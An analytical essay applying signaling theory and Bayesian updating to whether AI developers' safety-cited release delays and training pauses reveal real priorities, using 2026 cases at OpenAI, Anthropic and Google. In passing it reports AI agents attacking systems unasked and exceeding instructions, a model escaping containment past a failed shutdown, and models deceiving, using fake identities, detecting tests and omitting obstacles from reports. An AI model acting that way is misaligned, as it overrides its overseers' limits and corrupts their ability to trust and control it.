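# Can voluntary release delays reveal an AI developer's safety priorities?

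## What a release delay could tell an outsider

A release delay is a developer's decision to launch an AI model later than it could have, or not at all. Since 2019, several of the companies that build the most capable models have delayed or withheld a model, citing safety. Regulators, rivals, job candidates, customers and investors would like to know what such a decision shows about the company, particularly whether it would accept a loss to spare other people harm. If there is evidence of how managers weigh safety against profit, it is in board discussions and internal test results that outsiders do not see. Asking the company helps little, because a reputation for caution is profitable whatever the company's real priorities are, so every developer has a reason to say it puts safety first.

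Even an honest developer has trouble proving its priorities to outsiders. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, writes that the most persuasive evidence may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and that whether a general-purpose system does harm can depend on who uses it. Volkswagen misled regulators about its cars' emissions, even though cars are a far narrower technology than AI.

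### Types and signals

In game theory, a sender's type is the private fact about it that outsiders want to infer. Here the sender is the developer, and its type is how much weight it gives safety relative to profit. That weight could take any value, but two types are enough for most of the reasoning. A committed developer would give up some profit to reduce harm to others. An imitator cares only about profit but would like to be seen as committed. An imitator need not be reckless, or even dishonest. It will test a model thoroughly and delay its release whenever a bad launch would cost it more than a late one.

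Outsiders have two kinds of evidence, cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, whether true or false. A costly signal is an observable action whose cost may make it informative about the sender's type, though cost alone is not enough. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who can observe applicants' education but not their ability. Education distinguishes able applicants only if they can acquire it at a lower cost than less able ones. If the cost is the same for everyone, applicants facing the same wage offers get the same amount of education, and employers learn nothing from a diploma. Similarly, a delay distinguishes a committed developer from an imitator only if it is harder for the imitator to bear, after accounting for what each gets back.

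Two kinds of equilibrium can follow. An equilibrium is a stable outcome in which no one could do better by changing course alone, given how the others behave and what they believe. In a separating equilibrium, committed developers delay and imitators launch, so outsiders can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, both types make the same choice, so outsiders cannot tell from it which type a developer is.

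### Five things people call a delay

News reports use the word "delay" for decisions that differ a good deal in what they cost and in who made them.

- A postponed launch. The model is ready and the developer picks a later date, losing the sales of the interval and perhaps some customers to a rival.
- A cancelled launch. The developer never sells the model. The loss can be large, but it is also easy to overstate, since a company may drop a weak product and mention safety on the way out.
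- Access for selected users only. Security firms or trusted partners get the model and the public does not. The developer may go on earning revenue, and attention, from a product it has officially held back.
- A training pause. The developer puts off building a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). There is no finished product to withhold, so the cost comes later and is harder to estimate.
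- A hold that a government orders. On the calendar this looks just like a postponed launch.

The first two are release delays in the strict sense, and restricted access is a delay for everyone still waiting for access. A training pause is a separate decision and needs separate evidence. Spence used "signal" for attributes a person can alter and "index" for those a person can't, such as age, so the government's compulsory hold, which the developer doesn't choose, is an index. It may reveal what officials think of the model, but it isn't evidence of what the developer would have done without the hold.

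### Who is watching, and what they have to decide

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers convey that their work is good for society, and notes that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may each read the same signal differently. These groups also have different decisions to make. A regulator has to decide how closely to inspect a company and whether to accept its voluntary promises in place of binding rules, while a customer has to decide whether to build a business on the company's models.

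A rival has to decide whether it can be careful without falling behind. Brundage observes that competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, because they then no longer need to skip precautions to keep up. An investor may well hope to find the opposite, because any profit the company gave up for safety would reduce the investor's returns.

Competition for recruits gives AI companies a reason to copy each other's responsible practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who recalls that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take an interest in the practice too. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it will get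 them hired. It is also hard to infer a company's priorities from such a practice, because if it brings in scarce engineers, even a company with no concern for safety has a good reason to adopt it.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain an observer needs to be. A customer who wrongly trusts a developer that only imitates a careful one can usually change supplier, but a regulator who waives an inspection on the same evidence may be unable to correct the mistake later.

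### Why words alone settle little

Talk can convey information even when lying carries no penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, whose ability may be high or low, and a firm that must put her in a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that she wants it whatever her ability, she claims high ability either way and the firm learns nothing.

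A developer that talks about its safety priorities usually wants the regulator's trust, the recruit's acceptance and the customer's contract, whether it is committed to safety or imitating developers that are. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk, that if the speaker always prefers the same one of the listener's two possible actions, the message is not informative in any equilibrium.

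*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of cases between these extremes, where a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only by a limited amount. Suppose that a developer's weight on safety is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that the developer would like outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. It doesn't want to appear wholly devoted to safety, because people would then expect it to make correspondingly large sacrifices. Outsiders cannot rely on exact claims in this case, because if they did, every developer would add 0.1 to its true figure.

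Developers can still tell outsiders something by choosing between two words, "low" and "high." The dividing line is 0.3, according to the formula in Wolitzky's notes. Developers below it say "low" and those above it say "high," and outsiders estimate the middle of the corresponding range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like outsiders to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching words. Developers on either side of the line strictly prefer the word that fits them. The line moves down as developers want to exaggerate more, and once they want to exaggerate by 0.25, they all use the same word.

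A company asking a regulator to leave it alone has an almost unlimited incentive to exaggerate. Rosenstock reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra: declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because they don't reliably accompany ethical conduct. One of the tests Rosenstock proposes for any signal is how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for. A company can easily issue a press release without doing what it says.

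### The statements of September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies made nearly the same appeal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access at every leading developer, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and without conditions.

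Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

A listener should have expected roughly these four statements whether all four companies were committed, only one was, or none were. Berkowitz describes a motive that any developer would share. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators had found that cracking down on AI could win them political support, and publicly embracing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The timing is consistent with that motive. In January of the same year, Amodei's essay "The Adolescence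 of Technology" had dismissed the idea of substantially slowing the technology as untenable. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei may have changed his mind because of new evidence, but that evidence arrived at the same time as the new political pressure, and either would have led an imitator to say the same words.

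Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, that night dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks said, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they regulate. The leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

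The sharpest published objection came five days later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to put off Anthropic's stock market listing. (The company went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion, ABC News reports.) Karpf adds that the proposals would oblige competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and that evaluators without legal powers would be less like bank supervisors, who are backed by the threat of fines, than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse. A summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), argues that companies will slow themselves down if they are made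 liable for the damage their products do and the rules are strictly enforced.

The two-type model defines a committed developer as one that would give up some profit, but it leaves out how much, which is what Karpf's objection is about. The listing is weaker evidence on that point than it looks, because a developer that believed it had to stay at the front to do any good would also want the money. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less than Amodei, announced the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was at least a decision rather than an opinion, though companies also delay listings for ordinary financial reasons.

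There is still some reason to take the September statements seriously. Part of what the companies said can be checked, such as whether outside evaluators have desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic. ABC News reports that Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The concern also predates the final weeks of the election season. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

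That pressure also explains why a developer committed to safety might call for delay without delaying its own releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation that is missing. The argument is reasonable, but a developer imitating commitment would make it too, so hearing it should change an outsider's view of the developer's commitment very little in either direction.

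Farrell and Rabin acknowledge in a footnote that people lie less than the theory predicts, and an executive's sincerity is some evidence of a developer's priorities. Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's statements with its conduct. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but not always.

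### How far a delay should move an observer

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a delay should change their estimate that the developer is committed. The calculation requires three probabilities: that the developer is committed, as estimated before the delay; that a committed developer would delay in these circumstances; and that an imitator would.

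Take a starting probability of 0.30, and suppose that committed developers delay with probability 0.6 and imitators with probability 0.2. Picture 100 developers like this one. Thirty are committed, and 18 of them delay. Seventy are imitators, and 14 of them delay. That makes 32 delays, of which 18 come from committed developers, and 18 divided by 32 is about 0.56. In symbols:

P(committed | delay) = (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

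The observer at first thought the developer was probably an imitator, and now thinks it is slightly more likely than not to be committed to safety. That may be enough for a customer, but few regulators would waive an inspection because of it.

If imitators also delay with probability 0.6, perhaps because the model has a fault that would embarrass any seller, then 18 committed developers and 42 imitators delay. The probability that a developer who delays is committed is therefore 18/60, or 0.30, the same as the observer's estimate before the delay. The observer learns nothing about the developer's commitment, even though the delay may have cost just as much as before.

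The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a delay from a committed developer divided by the probability of one from an imitator. The ratio is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. If delays in the first case were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the result would still be 0.56. The table adds a third case, in which committed developers seldom delay because they expect a rival to take their place.

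| Committed developer delays | Imitator delays | Probability committed, after a delay | Probability committed, after no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

If a delay would have been good evidence of commitment, an on-time launch is evidence against it. In the first row, an on-time launch lowers the probability of commitment from 0.30 to 0.18 (last column). If Anthropic is right that slowing down alone achieves little, the third row is closer to the truth, and neither a delay nor an on-time launch is strong evidence.

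Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, so observers have to estimate them case by case. Most disagreements will be about how likely an imitator is to delay. Suppose two people are each 30 percent sure that a developer is committed, and both think a committed developer would delay with probability 0.6. After a delay, the one who thinks an imitator would delay one time in twenty should be 84 percent sure that the developer is committed, while the one who thinks an imitator would be just as likely to delay should still be 30 percent sure.

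## Finding out whether the developer chose the delay

The calculations so far assumed that the developer could have launched on time, which an outsider often doesn't know. In the earlier example, committed developers delay with probability 0.6 and imitators with probability 0.2. Suppose there is also an even chance that some obstacle would have stopped any developer from launching, such as a model too weak to sell or an order from a regulator. Of 30 committed developers, 15 cannot launch, and 9 of the other 15 choose to wait. Of 70 imitators, 35 cannot launch, and 7 of the other 35 choose to wait. Committed developers then account for 24 of the 66 delays, so a delay raises the probability that a developer is committed from 0.30 to only 0.36.

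An observer who rules out the obstacle should return to an estimate of 0.56, and one who confirms it should stay at 0.30. It therefore helps to start by asking what the company planned to launch, when, and what stopped it.

### Five other explanations

A developer that cites safety as the reason for a delay may be telling the truth and still have had another reason to wait. Five such reasons are common enough to check for every time.

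| Other explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performance | Missed internal targets, late changes to the training data, staff who complain of falling behind | Strong test results dated before the delay |
| Too little computing power | Tight usage limits on existing products, late data centers | Another large model launched in the same weeks |
| A security incident | A breach or malfunction shortly before the decision | A decision that came before the incident |
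| Legal exposure | Open investigations, lawsuits, bills aimed at the company | A delay that began before any legal threat |
| A government request | Orders, letters, officials' statements | Officials who publicly oppose slowing down |

The most useful evidence is a launch plan that became public before any problems arose, because nobody can tell how late a model is without a planned date. Dated test results help if someone outside the company can see the scores. Staff accounts tend to be informative about weak performance, since frustrated engineers talk to reporters, but few employees know what the company's lawyers advised. Regulators' records should settle whether a government intervened, if the government releases them.

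These explanations can all be true at once, and a company with three reasons to wait will naturally mention the one that makes it look best. An observer needs to determine only whether the other reasons would have been enough to delay the release without any concern for safety.

### Delays at Google and in Washington

Some delays are easy to classify. In July 2026, Google was months late with its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because it was still trying to improve the model's abilities, particularly in coding, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg News report. InternetUA's *Google затримує випуск своєї найпотужнішої ШІ-моделі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, gives more detail. People had expected the launch at Google's developer conference in May. In late June, the company updated the model's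 training data, and the results were disappointing. Engineers, researchers and managers were frustrated, and many feared that Google would lose ground to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The expected date, the test results and the staff accounts suggest that weak performance caused the delay, and the reports give no safety reason. Any developer might hold back a flagship model that codes worse than its rivals' models, so the delay shows nothing about how Google weighs safety.

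A delay is just as uninformative about a developer's safety priorities when the record clearly shows that a government imposed it, because the developer had no choice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

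OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less obvious case, because OpenAI initially limited its release at the government's request, and a company can in principle refuse a request. An executive order that month had set up a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to top models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. If so, an imitator would have agreed to the request about as readily as a committed developer, especially after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

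The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders have therefore had trouble since June ruling out a private request behind any American delay, and they have to rely on what officials say in public.

### The August limits on Astra

OpenAI slowed or stopped work for safety reasons several times between July and September 2026. It was freer to continue as planned in some cases than in others.

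They began with the attack on Hugging Face. Right afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let individual projects resume as it secured them, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score.)

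On August 7, OpenAI announced limits on an unreleased model called Astra. Based on internal tests over the preceding days, it had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI suspended any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On August 18, it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

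The hold on that run lasted until August 28. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the critical level, said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and judged its safeguards good enough to launch. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

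Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how late the launch was, because the company had not published a launch date. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give one even on September 1. The launch came 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI may have needed some of those days for ordinary preparation.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in December 2023, required the company to slow down. The August limits were therefore less voluntary than they seem, though OpenAI set the rule itself. OpenAI also grades its own models, and a less scrupulous company could have decided that the test results fell just short of critical. That would have been risky, since outside security researchers would soon have had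 access to the model.

The framework explains the limits on Astra better than it explains the two-week pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," and that the framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the two-week pause to July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. If the date is right, OpenAI stopped training before it had concluded anything about Astra, and the attack is the more likely cause. OpenAI's own account from September fits this order, since it describes a pause "after" the incident to strengthen the systems it uses for training.

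That August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's commitment, because a company can reorganize a team without abandoning its work, and OpenAI applied the framework to Astra two weeks later.

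### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 25, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while using federal government websites over the summer. But the company linked the pause to a separate event on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A research model had escaped a restricted training environment, and the automatic shutdown had failed, so the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

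The suspension covered training, evaluation and any use of these models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It abandoned the run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new one. By October 23, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI was resuming frontier training.

A government request probably doesn't explain this pause. Condon reports that President Trump, asked about AI risks around that time, said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes."

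The pause also left OpenAI free to sell what it had already built. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, reports that OpenAI released a new model rated critical for cybersecurity four days after the pause began.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came on Monday, September 28, and unlike the pause, it concerned a product that was nearly ready. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This time outsiders know roughly when the launch was planned, because the Wall Street Journal had learned of a plan to launch in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The same report said people expected the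 model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which counts against weak performance as the hidden reason. Lack of computing power doesn't fit well either, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) paraphrases the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its authority in pursuit of a task.

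Most of the academics who commented the next day, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, approved of the halt, and most wanted someone other than OpenAI to make such decisions in future. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it great news that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but wanted a way to find out how they reach the decision. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the halt one small step and asked for regulation led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right and found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

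Baronchelli also pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders know in broad terms which tests the model failed, and they have the word of a named executive, but they cannot compare its scores with those of the models OpenAI did release.

In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, though in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Jackson had reported in September that OpenAI meant to keep using GPT-6.1's underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. A better Astra arrived about a month after the planned date under a different version number, so to customers the cancelled launch looks much like a postponed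 one.

### Would an imitator have stopped too?

By late September OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation, which TechSpot traces to the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers had been stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill since at least August. The company had also just learned that its automatic shutdown didn't work. Even a developer that didn't care about anyone else's safety would be reluctant to keep training then, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and new laws, and it might lose its customers' trust.

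Suppose that a committed developer in this position would pause training with probability 0.95, and an imitator with probability 0.80. Starting from 0.30 again:

P(committed | pause) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring alone took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Yet on these figures, the pause should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that OpenAI prioritizes safety by only four percentage points, because nearly any developer would have accepted the same expense and delays.

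Continuing to train would have been far more revealing than pausing. With the same probabilities, the chance that a developer that kept training was committed would be 0.015 / 0.155, or about 0.10. A pause is close to the least an outsider should expect after a serious incident.

Anthropic's behavior suggests that 0.95 and 0.80 may both be too high. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. But on August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It did postpone a training run in November. So a developer could keep going after incidents of this kind, and Anthropic did, even though it has the stronger reputation for caution. Lowering the probabilities to 0.70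 and 0.50 gives 0.38, still a small change from 0.30.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The reports mention no outside victim and no order from a regulator, only poor results on tests that OpenAI ran itself and could have kept private. OpenAI could also have released the model with restrictions, as it did weeks earlier with GPT-6 Astra, which launched with extra monitoring and with its strongest cyber tools reserved for selected testers. The timing was also bad for business, since OpenAI's developer conference was the next day and Jackson notes that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

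Jackson concludes that the company deserves "a fair bit of credit," but an imitator might have done the same for several reasons. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, as Baronchelli's comparison with brakes implies, and business customers would soon have noticed. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best product, was less than four weeks old and still selling, so the company was giving up only an improvement to it.

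The October date may also have been in doubt already. The suspension that began on September 25 covered evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. If GPT-6.1 Astra was among them, OpenAI could not have finished testing it while the suspension lasted, and on October 23 the company was still writing about resuming this work. In that case, it cancelled a launch it would probably have missed anyway. Nobody has reported whether the suspension applied to this model, and knowing that would be more useful than any further statement about the company's motives.

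Allowing for all this, an imitator seems less likely to have cancelled the launch than to have paused training, though cancelling was still far from unlikely. If a committed developer was between one and a half and two times as likely as an imitator to cancel, the estimate rises from 0.34 to between 0.43 and 0.50. These ratios have to take the earlier pause into account, because any developer, including an imitator, that had just stopped training over one model's misconduct would have looked foolish releasing another that failed its conduct tests.

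A reader who thinks the evaluation freeze had already ruled out an October launch should stay at 0.34. A reader confident that the model could have launched on schedule, and that customers would have tolerated its faults, could reasonably go above 0.50.

### Delays that nobody announces

OpenAI told reporters about its two-week pause only after it had ended. If it had said nothing, the public would probably never have known. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. The word "public" is necessary because other developers may have done the same without telling anyone.

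The calculation also has to account for unannounced delays, because outsiders see only the delays that someone has made public, and the two types of developer may differ in how often they announce one. In the earlier example, the probability of a delay was 0.6 for a committed developer and 0.2 for an imitator. Suppose that imitators announce every delay because they want the publicity, while committed developers announce only half of theirs because they would rather not advertise a model's weaknesses. The probability of an announced delay is then 0.3 for a committed developer and 0.2 for an imitator. After hearing of one, an observer should be 39 percent sure that the developer is committed, down from 56 percent. If instead committed developers announce every delay and imitators announce only half, the figure rises to 72 percent. Nobody knows which adjustment is right, because outsiders can't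 count the unannounced delays.

OpenAI doesn't seem to disclose all bad news promptly. According to TechSpot, one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Jackson writes that OpenAI had known for weeks before it told officials. A company that can withhold news of an incident for weeks can also choose a convenient time to reveal a pause.

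Developers also choose what to call a delay. 陈 (2026), in *推迟发布旗舰AI模型，谷歌重挫4.44%* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Google's problems with Gemini 3.5 Pro came out through Bloomberg's sources and that Google's shares closed down 4.44 percent that day. A company in that position could be tempted to blame safety, which sounds better than falling behind on coding. But citing safety can also alarm investors. Jackson sees signs that by September investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and thinks OpenAI must have noticed before it spoke about GPT-6.1.

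The hardest cases to see are models that a company released despite having reason to hold them back. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reports that in simulations the model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and used fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it did not try to cheat in a test the company had built after the Hugging Face attack.

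The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, since the tests were different and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. But OpenAI decided which model to withhold and which to sell based on its own tests. Someone who saw only the GPT-6.1 announcement would have learned that one model failed those tests, but not that another passed them and then did badly on tests run by someone else.

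## Calculating when a delay separates committed developers from others

The estimates for OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 relied on guesses about how likely an imitator would have been to do the same. Signaling theory can replace some of this guesswork, because an imitator's choice depends on what it loses by delaying and what it gains by being believed. In the simplest model, those two amounts and the committed developer's concern about harm determine how many weeks a delay must last before outsiders can learn anything from it.

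### The separation condition

Suppose outsiders assume a developer is committed if it delays a launch by at least T weeks, and an imitator if it launches sooner. Either type gains R in contracts, recruits and lighter regulation if outsiders believe it is committed. Each week of delay reduces profit by k. A committed developer also cares about the harm that another week of testing prevents, and would give up v in profit to prevent it. A week of delay is therefore a net loss of k for an imitator but only k − v for a committed developer.

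The model assumes that v is smaller than k. If v were larger, a committed developer would delay even if nobody saw or rewarded the delay.

Both types choose between launching on time and waiting exactly T weeks, since a shorter delay earns nothing and a longer one earns nothing extra. An imitator launches on time if waiting would cost at least as much as it brings in, so kT must be at least R. A committed developer waits if waiting costs no more than it brings in, so (k − v)T must be at most R. Together:

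R/k ≤ T ≤ R/(k − v)

Suppose being believed is worth $600 million, each week of delay costs $100 million in profit, and a committed developer values the harm avoided at $40 million a week. The shortest delay that separates committed developers from others is then 600/100, or 6 weeks, and the longest is 600/(100 − 40), or 10 weeks.

| Delay that outsiders require | Imitator's net gain from waiting | Committed developer's net gain from waiting | Who waits |
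|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $200 million | $360 million | Both |
| 6 weeks | 0 | $240 million | Committed only |
| 8 weeks | −$200 million | $120 million | Committed only |
| 10 weeks | −$400 million | 0 | Committed only |
| 12 weeks | −$600 million | −$120 million | Neither |

(At exactly 6 and 10 weeks, one type is indifferent, and the table assumes that it does what outsiders expect.)

If outsiders required only a 4-week delay, an imitator would lose $400 million by waiting and gain $600 million by being believed, a net gain of $200 million. Both types would wait, and outsiders would eventually stop trusting a 4-week delay after discovering that many of the developers they had trusted were imitators. Spence builds this correction into the definition of equilibrium, in which employers' beliefs are stable only if the people they hire turn out as expected.

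Spence's example has the same structure. Less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2, so a worker gains 1 if employers believe the worker is able. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. Education separates the two groups if employers require between 1 and 2 units.

The condition depends only on ratios, so an observer can apply it without dollar figures. R/k is the value of a reputation for caution, measured in weeks of lost profit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first announcing limits on it. Even if all 27 days were delay, an imitator would have waited just as long if a reputation for caution was worth more to it than about four weeks of lost profit.

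The range of delays that separate the types shrinks quickly as the committed developer's concern about harm gets weaker. If v is $10 million instead of $40 million, the range runs from 6 weeks to about 6.7, and outsiders would have to know R and k almost exactly to set the right requirement. Some delay in the range must also be feasible. Spence gives the example of workers who can get only one unit of education or three, where one is too few to distinguish the able workers and three are not worth it to them. With these numbers, a developer that has to launch either within 4 weeks or in the next quarter, 13 weeks later, cannot prove its commitment.

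### Why the shortest separating delay is singled out

Outsiders could require any delay from 6 to 10 weeks, and their beliefs would prove correct. As Spence points out about education, raising the requirement doesn't improve the sorting, so the longer delays are wasteful. A committed developer gains a net $240 million at 6 weeks and nothing at 10, while an imitator launches on time and gets nothing in either case.

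In other equilibria, outsiders learn nothing. Suppose 30 percent of developers are committed, as in the earlier examples, and outsiders reward a developer in proportion to their confidence in it. A developer they know nothing about then gets 30 percent of $600 million, or $180 million. If it takes an 8-week delay to convince them, a committed developer that waits nets $120 million, less than the $180 million it gets by launching on time. Nobody delays, so outsiders never find out that their requirement was too strict.

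In another of these equilibria, every developer waits a week and a half because outsiders assume that any developer that launches sooner is an imitator. An imitator complies because the delay costs it $150 million and protects its $180 million, and the committed developer complies too. Spence describes the same outcome in hiring, where a job can have a stable educational requirement that conveys no information about the people who meet it. A short safety review that every developer announces before every launch could be such a requirement.

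Game theorists usually narrow down these possibilities with the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. It is a form of forward induction, in which observers draw conclusions from what a player has just given up. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, gives two conditions that together rule out an equilibrium. The first is that some type would strictly gain from an unexpected action if others then recognized its type. The second is that no other type could strictly gain from the same action, whatever others believed.

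Suppose outsiders require a delay of 8 weeks and a developer unexpectedly launches after 7. An imitator would not do this, because it would lose $100 million even if everyone believed it was committed, and it would lose nothing by launching on time. A committed developer would net $180 million if believed, compared with $120 million if it waited 8 weeks. Outsiders should therefore conclude that the developer is committed, so they do not need to require 8 weeks. The same reasoning rules out every requirement longer than 6 weeks.

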